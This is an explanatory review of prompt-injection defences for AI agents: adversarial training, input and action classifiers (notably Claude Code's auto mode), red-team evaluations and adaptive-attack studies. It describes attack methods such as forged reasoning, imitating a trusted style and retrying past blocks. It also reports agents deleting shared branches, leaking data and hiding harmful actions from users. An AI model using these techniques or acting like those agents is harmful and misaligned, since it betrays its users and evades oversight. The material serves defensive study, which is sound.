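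OpenAI uses a similar cycle for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents automated attacks as a way to find and fix weaknesses before criminals use them. The company built an automated attacker from language models and trained it with reinforcement learning, according to CyberScoop. After the attacker uncovered a new class of injections, OpenAI shipped a retrained model and tighter safeguards, TechInformed reports. OpenAI doesn't expect the cycle to end, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

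### More attacks do not always make a safer model

The cycle works only if the defending model learns something new from the attacks found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker supplies better training data. It used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a language model to write injections. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

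He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 pairs from AgentDojo with three unfamiliar attacks. One was a fixed text, and in the other two a language model revised the injection up to about 250 times. The highest hijack rate among the three attacks was 47.5% for the copy trained with 7,132 attacks and 27.5% for the copy trained with 4,282.

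The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate recorded correct actions. They also built their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected, Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijack rate after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Hijack rate after supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
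| Attacks collected, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijack rate after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Hijack rate after supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

With 40 tasks, 47.5% is 19 hijacks and 27.5% is 11. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 41 percentage points. In the other three comparisons, RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two tasks apart, and one of those favours PISmith. The results show no reliable benefit from PISmith's larger collections, but they don't show harm either.

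He and colleagues think the reason is that the attacks lack variety. An attacking model is rewarded whenever an injection works, so once it finds a good trick it tends to repeat it. Both older tools are meant to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so the attacking model can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of versions of one trick may teach the defending model to resist only that trick.

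PIPETTE-Red measures how varied attacks are by the strategies they use. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, for instance by making the user's task look finished. An algorithm then reduces these descriptions to a dictionary of basic strategies. Each new successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 − *E*, where *E* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the dictionary explains the attack. The dictionary grows during training, so repeating a strategy soon earns almost no extra reward.

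Models trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks had the lowest hijack rate in all four comparisons. But its collections were also the largest, so either the variety or the number of attacks could explain this result. A better test used each tool's dictionary to explain attacks from an outside source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's dictionary stopped improving at a score of about 0.20 and PISmith's stayed flat or fell, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. A language model assigned these scores, and the researchers have not checked them against human judgement. They also say they have not established that low variety is the only cause.

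Supervised fine-tuning looks better than reinforcement learning in the table partly because it made the agents less capable. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and only 15.5% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. The complete PIPETTE method avoids this loss by giving the model more detailed feedback. Because the developer knows which words in each training example are the injection, they can calculate the probability of each token in the model's response twice, once with a note telling the model to ignore those words and once with a note telling it to obey them. Training rewards the tokens that are more likely with the first note. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

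PIPETTE also helped GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that already had instruction-hierarchy training. The stronger of the two revising attacks hijacked it on 92.5% of the tasks before PIPETTE and 10.0% after. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, so a better one might well succeed more often.

### Models judge a source partly by its style

A model could resist a planted command because it recognizes that the text came from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. Only the first would protect it against unfamiliar kinds of attack. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that current models rely mainly on resemblance.

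Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, then act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues added imitation reasoning to harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models that almost always refused such requests without it. About 60% of the attempts succeeded. Absurd reasoning, such as claiming the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, worked nearly as well as plausible reasoning. The researchers then had another model rephrase the imitation reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's typical turns of phrase. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

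These were jailbreaks, but the researchers also tested an agent that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send out a secret file. Ordinary injections worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. With forged reasoning added, the rates were between 56% and 70%.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled messages from real users as tool output. The classifiers still assigned a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

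This internal signal also predicted whether ordinary injections would succeed. In 1,000 attempts, the researchers gave an agent the same command in various framings, sometimes stating that it came from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the "user" signal was weakest and 70% when it was strongest.

A learned boundary is therefore a matter of degree, because the model uses both a text's label and its style as evidence of where it came from, and the attacker controls the style. Even though StruQ can reserve a marker that outsiders can't type, they can still imitate the style of a trusted source. This would also explain why a model can perform almost perfectly against familiar attacks and then fail against one with a new style.

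Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that today's defences work by memorising attacks. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because they ran their classifiers on four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and did not compare models before and after training such as SecAlign's or PIPETTE's. The models from He and colleagues resisted unfamiliar attacks on an unfamiliar benchmark, so they must have learned patterns much broader than a list of phrases. Ye and colleagues suggest using their classifiers to check whether a defence changes how the model internally represents who is speaking, which would be more informative than another benchmark score.

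*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to rank instructions by source increases the influence of untrusted text if the surrounding software gives that text a privileged label. The software must therefore label everything correctly.

Four ranks are also too few for many agents. An email assistant would give a message from the user's manager the same rank as one from a stranger, because both are tool output, though the user would want it to treat them differently. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on conflicts among many levels of authority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 42.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

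### How far training might go

Training has nevertheless made attacks much harder. In Anthropic's coding test of Sonnet 4.6, all 200 attempts per goal failed without additional safeguards, so the resistance came from the model itself. The 720 failed attempts on Claude's auto mode are weaker evidence for training, because a classifier was also running. In *AutoPI* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most robust of the models attacked, though some attacks still succeeded.

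Training can beat isolation on some measures. He et al. ran pre-written attacks against Qwen3-4B with various defences. With PIPETTE, a training defence, 0.48% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 57.9% of its tasks while under attack. With CaMeL, an isolation defence, 1.71% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks. Pre-written attacks are the easiest kind for a trained model to resist, so these results are better evidence of how much isolation limits an agent's usefulness than of which defence would stop a determined attacker.

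OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent would. The claim is modest, since fraudsters fool people every day, and it is plausible for ordinary deception. A model that knows how companies work and checks every request against the records should catch many lies that a tired employee would miss. Neither the model nor the employee can catch a lie when nothing available to them distinguishes it from the truth.

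The comparison with people is weaker for other kinds of injection. The Decoder calls OpenAI's similar comparison with online scams misleading. A person may believe a letter, but its phrasing alone will not make them mistake it for their own thoughts or an order from their employer. Models made roughly that mistake with the forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments, and greater intelligence may not prevent it.

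So far, there is also little evidence that models become more resistant as they become more capable. Of the three undefended models that He and colleagues attacked with their strongest method, Llama-3.1-8B was the worst at ordinary tasks and also the hardest to hijack. Attacks on it succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and 92.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. An agent has to be fairly competent to carry out an attacker's instructions. Guo and colleagues' training, by contrast, cut the success of human attackers by two thirds while the model's score on a test of difficult science questions stayed at 83%. These are small models, and the pattern may not hold for the largest, but it suggests that developers will have to keep training models specifically to resist prompt injection.

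OpenAI adds that relying on such a model is "not always feasible or cost-effective". A company with millions of emails to process will probably choose a cheaper one.

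## Classifiers that screen content and actions

A developer who doesn't want to rely entirely on an agent's training can add a classifier to judge whether incoming text is an attack or whether a proposed action fits the user's request. Screening actions partly avoids the difficulties of screening text, and most of the new evidence from 2026 is about actions.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose an agent reads a million documents, 100 of which contain an injection. A detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It catches 95 attacks, misses 5, and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless documents. Although both rates sound excellent, fewer than one alarm in 100 points to a real attack.

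The false alarms far outnumber the correct ones because attacks are rare. If 10,000 of the documents contained injections, as might happen in a public inbox targeted by criminals, the same detector would catch 9,500 attacks, miss 500 and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be correct.

A company can make the detector less sensitive. In the original example, this might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 70%. Somebody could look through the resulting 100 or so false alarms in an afternoon, but 30 of the 100 attacks would reach the agent.

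The right setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software blocks every flagged document, the agent loses nearly 10,000 documents that it may need. If a person reviews each alarm for one minute, the original detector creates about four weeks of full-time work. Someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next real one too. A milder response is to pass the document on with a warning. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like a hijacking attempt, the agent still receives it, along with a note to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. A false alarm then does little harm, so the probe can be more sensitive. But the warning only helps if the agent heeds it, which again depends on how well the developer trained it.

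### Spotting a lie without context

OpenAI has a deeper objection to what it calls "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary sorts an agent's inputs into attacks and ordinary text. It reports that these systems usually miss fully developed attacks, because finding them is as hard as detecting a lie, "and often without necessary context". One example is the restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's trials. It mentioned an earlier meeting and listed several office tasks, including submitting an employee's details to a compliance system. Many genuine emails do the same. Whether this one was an attack depended on whether the meeting had taken place and who ran the system, and a classifier could not tell either from the email alone.

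The objection is even stronger for the altered address in Bob's notes. A filter could look up the address in a company directory, but an ordinary program could do that just as well.

OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks firewalls miss, and its argument applies only to well-made attacks. A filter can still remove crude attempts with little computation, before they reach a model that might follow them. But it makes a poor last line of defence because the attacks that pass it will tend to be the more convincing ones. Attackers with access to a detector can also test their attacks against it.

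### Checking the action against the request

A classifier that examines actions has the user's request, which an input filter may lack. It can compare the action with that request without working out what caused the action.

Claude Code's auto mode works on this principle. The agent runs commands on a developer's computer and originally asked the user to approve most of them. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous: it may be overeager, it may misunderstand the consequences, an injection may have hijacked it, or it may have a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly on the first two, because it had real examples of them from internal use. In one case, an agent told to clean up old branches of a code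 repository deleted branches on the shared server. Anthropic holds that blocking a dangerous action is the right defence whatever the cause.

Ordinary code first checks each action against the rules in the user's settings, which can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets through actions that only read information and most edits to files inside the project, which developers can review and undo with version control. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any rule so broad that it would allow arbitrary code to run, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

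The version of the classifier that Anthropic described in March had two stages. The first gave a one-word verdict and had instructions to err towards blocking. The second stage ran only if that verdict was to block, and it reviewed the same material with step-by-step reasoning.

When an action is blocked, the agent learns the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

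An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent, which receives the instructions as if they came from a user. A task that nobody requested would then look authorised, so the classifier checks each task before the agent delegates it. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions before the first agent reads the results, in case the second agent encountered an injection.

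### Hard denials and fixed rules

Anthropic has also given the classifier a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A model decides whether an action counts as a "hard deny", and it may decide wrongly, so these controls are not deterministic. For users who need certainty, Anthropic's documentation recommends a deny rule in Claude Code's settings, which is closer to a guarantee because ordinary code enforces it in every mode. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything yet, the classifier treats that as a prohibition too. But the classifier rereads the conversation for every check, so the prohibition can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session, while a deny rule stays in force. However, a deny rule matches commands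 as written, so it may miss another command with the same effect.

### Why the classifier doesn't see tool results

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file searches. According to the current documentation, it also receives CLAUDE.md, a file in which users keep standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code removes the tool results, so hostile text in a web page or file cannot manipulate the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's own explanations. An agent that has talked itself into a bad action might otherwise talk the classifier into it too, for example by asserting that the user had already agreed. (The documentation describes these exclusions for checks that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead.)

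In return, Anthropic accepts that the classifier has less information. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the example of Bob's document, it would read the user's request and the email to an unfamiliar address, but not the notes that connect them. Giving it the notes would not help if an attacker had altered them, because the false address would then appear to come from the right source.

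Anthropic tried other arrangements before settling on this one. Adding tool results and the agent's explanations made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read. The classifier missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Ordinary code can collect context for a classifier without exposing the classifier to an attacker's text. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work itself and gives the classifier the result. It also looks up whether a repository is public or private before code goes there, since a transfer that is routine for a private repository may be a leak if the repository is public.

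Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) treats how much information a monitor should receive as an open question. A monitor can't judge an action with too little information, but too much makes it slower, more expensive and exposed to injection. Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also asks when a monitor should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it may stop harmless work, but waiting until the change runs leaves fewer chances to catch it.

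### Error rates in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage made the system usable by cutting false alarms by about 95%, but the share of misses rose to two and a half times its earlier level in the second set and roughly tripled in the third. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", although with only 52 cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The figures also come from an older classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

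In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) is asking for tidying, but the agent may overwrite the branch's history. The classifier accepted apparent approval without checking whether it covered such a drastic action. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but no version helped more than it hurt. The user's request gives an action classifier an advantage over an input filter, but requests are often vague, and that vagueness can also benefit a hijacked agent.

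The miss rate also shows why auto mode limits repeated blocks. If each attempt to send data out had an independent 5.7% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed 16% of the time, and at least one of 20 would succeed 69% of the time. These figures are probably too high because, as in Anthropic's tests with repeated attacks, some actions will fail every time. Still, an agent that could keep retrying for hours would have a much better chance than either figure.

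False alarms matter less here than for an input filter, because a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another method, but they make the number of blocks hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 safe actions would have a 9.5% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could explain the Gusto figure.

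### How closely people read approval prompts

Few reviewers are careful, so a classifier that misses one dangerous action in ten looks worse beside a careful reviewer than beside a typical one. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. By August the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

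That percentage alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of plans, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. Many also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, often one broad enough to cover almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

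Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

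Auto mode missed 116 commands, and Anthropic reports that people refused only six of them. If human refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's errors, the testers should have caught about 16, so the classifier and the tired testers tended to miss the same commands. Adding a typical tester after the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

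The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. The experiment also did not involve prompt injection. The vendor chose the commands, and an attacker would choose less obvious ones. The result is good evidence for replacing routine clicks with a classifier, but the experiment did not measure the failure rate under attack.

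Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be lower there even if auto mode prevented nothing.

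### Testing the classifier with attacks

When an agent resists an injection, it takes no harmful action for the action classifier to catch. Testers can insert harmful actions into a session themselves to learn how the classifier performs when an agent does act harmfully. Apollo Research did this in a two-week pilot with Anthropic, placing synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. The attacks covered data theft, threats related to AI safety, and a wide range of other failures.

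Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about repositories and data. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the unseen ones are the better test. On those, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it let through about 2% of those it had previously caught. If 12% of the unseen attacks had passed at first, about 8% would have passed after the changes. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic adds that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. That's fair, but a real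 attacker would look for the same weaknesses.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran the evaluation in which no injection succeeded against auto mode. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. In each scenario, text from an outside source was meant to make a coding agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. The models in auto mode were Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

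Testers ran the same scenarios on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Three Claude models, all checks off (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

The first row is weak evidence about classifiers because the second shows that the models resisted almost every attack without auto mode's checks. If the 0.09% average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, it represents two successes in 2,160, so the checks had at most two attacks to stop. The zero is therefore mostly due to training, and the test could hardly have distinguished an excellent classifier from a mediocre one.

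Codex gives a clearer sign that outside checks can help, since 137 attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 42 in Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent in that mode still works inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews its requests to go beyond those limits, considering what the user intended and the likely impact. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so Trajectory Labs' figures can't separate the effects of the two.

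The comparison between companies also needs care, because Trajectory Labs supplied its own connection to the browser, so the test left out protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their browser products. OpenAI's model did worst on tasks that required it to work from screenshots. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the true success rate holds only if all 720 attempts on a model were independent. The attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario mostly show whether that particular attack works some of the time. If the repeats added no information, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The correct bound is somewhere between these two figures. For attacks of a new design, 4% is more relevant, because only new scenarios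 test new designs.

Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison. The attacks were therefore new to every model tested, which was fair to OpenAI, but nobody had refined them against Opus 5 or the classifier. An attacker with access to Claude Code can refine attacks against the actual product.

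A much larger test that also recorded no successful attacks has the same weakness. Fernando Irarrázaval, a developer, invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts worked, but Willison noted that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

### The dispute in August 2026

Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but two of its employees have expressed more confidence. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the August announcement could have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

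Willison agreed with Anthropic about approval fatigue and thought auto mode was better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could handle a third-party software package whose instructions include a setup step that runs malicious code. Developers follow such instructions every day. The command fits the user's request and looks like normal work, and the harm is in a program the classifier has not examined.

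By default, auto mode blocks downloading and running code from unknown places, and allows installing packages that the project already lists. These rules reduce the risk, but the classifier still assesses whether a package looks expected, and a package can look expected without being safe. Willison concluded that he would rather find ways to run agents without access to anything an attacker could use.

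Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) says that the security researcher Johann Rehberger soon reported successful attacks on auto mode in small samples. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* notes that five runs can show that an attack works under certain conditions, but not how likely it is to affect a given user. Even five successes out of five would be consistent with a true success rate just under 50%.

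A commenter on the forum Lobsters objected that this wasn't prompt injection, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison accepted the point and called the attack a "confused environment attack". On that reading, Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the zero that Trajectory Labs found when it tested injections. It still counts against auto mode, because Anthropic's stated reason for checking actions was that the check should work whatever caused the dangerous action.

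Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative". The reported explanation, apparently in Rehberger's paraphrase, was that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access. If the paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic and Willison hardly disagree about what a classifier can guarantee, but they differ over whether most users need more than a classifier.

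### Beyond coding

Anthropic had given a similar caveat in its August announcement, writing that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it had conceded that auto mode might be worse for anyone who actually examined every action.

Anthropic has nevertheless extended auto mode well beyond the original product. On October 22, 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Recent versions of Claude Code now usually start in auto mode on every plan, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

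Anthropic's published figures cover only Claude Code, and some may not apply to other apps. Auto mode can leave most file edits unchecked because a programmer can inspect and reverse them, but an agent that uses a browser for office work may submit a form or send a message that can't be undone. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, about a tool for handing web tasks to the model, acknowledges that the browser has the same injection risks as similar agents. It says the safeguards include checking the agent's actions against the user's request. Those checks may work as well on invoices and sales records as on code, but a test on coding commands can't establish that.

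## What happens when attackers adapt to a defence

Trajectory Labs did not refine its 720 attacks against auto mode itself, and most published tests of defences omit this step too. A developer can adjust a defence until it stops every attack on a known list, but an attacker can then change an attack until it gets past the finished defence. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated optimisation to find effective ones. Developers still tested their defences mainly on fixed templates, which Wang and colleagues say creates a "false sense of security".

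### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers follow a rule from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, since an army can change a key quickly but cannot easily replace a whole system. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) apply this rule to agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* by assuming that the attacker knows the prompt templates and the tools. This is fairly realistic, since researchers publish their defences and companies document their products.

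A test that follows this rule has to include a serious attempt to break the defence, and even then a failed attempt proves little. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defence, reports attacks on its own models using PISmith. Against most of the defended models, PISmith never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because a better attacker might have achieved a first success and learned from it.

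### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. Its 14 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another. Nasr and colleagues chose 12 published defences from four families:

- Prompting defences change the wording around untrusted text. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The third, RPO, is for jailbreaks.
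- Training defences include StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and also Circuit Breakers, which is for jailbreaks.
- The filters are four detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly cannot know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway.

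The researchers used four attack methods, each of which repeatedly proposed text, scored the result and revised the best candidates. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose better words, though the researchers considered them unreliable. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising injections eight at a time, and another model scored each result from 1 to 10. The fourth method was a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text.

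The table shows the results for the ten defences against prompt injection. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for all of them except StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Data Sentinel. The static attack is one fixed template from the AgentDojo benchmark, and a query is one trial against the defended system.

| Family | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
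| None | Undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Training | StruQ | 2% or less (original tests) | 100% | not given |
| Training | Meta SecAlign (70B) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
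| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | near zero (original tests) | bypassed in every case | not given |

The two jailbreak defences did no better, with adaptive attacks succeeding 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

The static template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence in place, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A defence that did nothing would therefore have received a perfect score on GPT-5 Mini in the static test.

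The attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps a defence. On an agent running Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked. When the researchers gave the attacking model a full description, it soon found injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%. Data Sentinel's key stayed secret, but the attack still worked because it let the model repeat the key correctly and redefined the task in the same text.

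PIGuard looks like the best of the filters, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a filter. Nobody knows how much of its resistance to attacks PIGuard would keep if its developers reduced the false alarms to a tolerable level.

Human contestants did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it sets hundreds of them against a single run, and the best individual succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, although contestants collectively beat it. A company that faces many attackers should worry more about the collective result than about the low success rate of individual submissions.

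### What the twelve results leave open

None of the 12 defences was an isolation design. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because the study's attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks, and that a fair test would use tasks in which the plan depends on what the agent reads. The study is therefore strong evidence against the defences it broke, but its only evidence for isolation is that the researchers expected their attack to fail on most of these tasks.

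The success rates are not comparable across defences because success was defined differently. It meant printing a certain phrase for StruQ, switching between two text-sorting tasks for Data Sentinel, and taking an unauthorised action in AgentDojo for most of the others. The static template also had only one try per scenario, while the adaptive search had up to 800 and needed only one success. Some of the gap between the static and adaptive columns therefore comes from repetition, though the medians suggest that the search rarely needed hundreds of tries.

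The test conditions favoured the attackers. When they attacked a filter, they could see its confidence score, which a real product would probably hide. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. All the models used are now old, and each defence was mostly tested by itself. The exceptions were agents that combined Meta SecAlign's model with one of the other defences, and the search still succeeded against them in 64% to 99% of scenarios.

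Other researchers have found the same pattern, with smaller gaps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which argues for combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one, using the small model Qwen3-4B. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Adaptive tests depend on the attacker's skill, so a defence that passes one may still fail against a stronger attacker.

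### Public competitions

One way to get stronger attackers is to pay the public. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes that Gray Swan, the maker of Shade, ran in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user a reply that concealed it.

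In a prompt injection contest, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They kept succeeding against each model at a roughly steady rate, so they were not running out of ideas when the contest ended.

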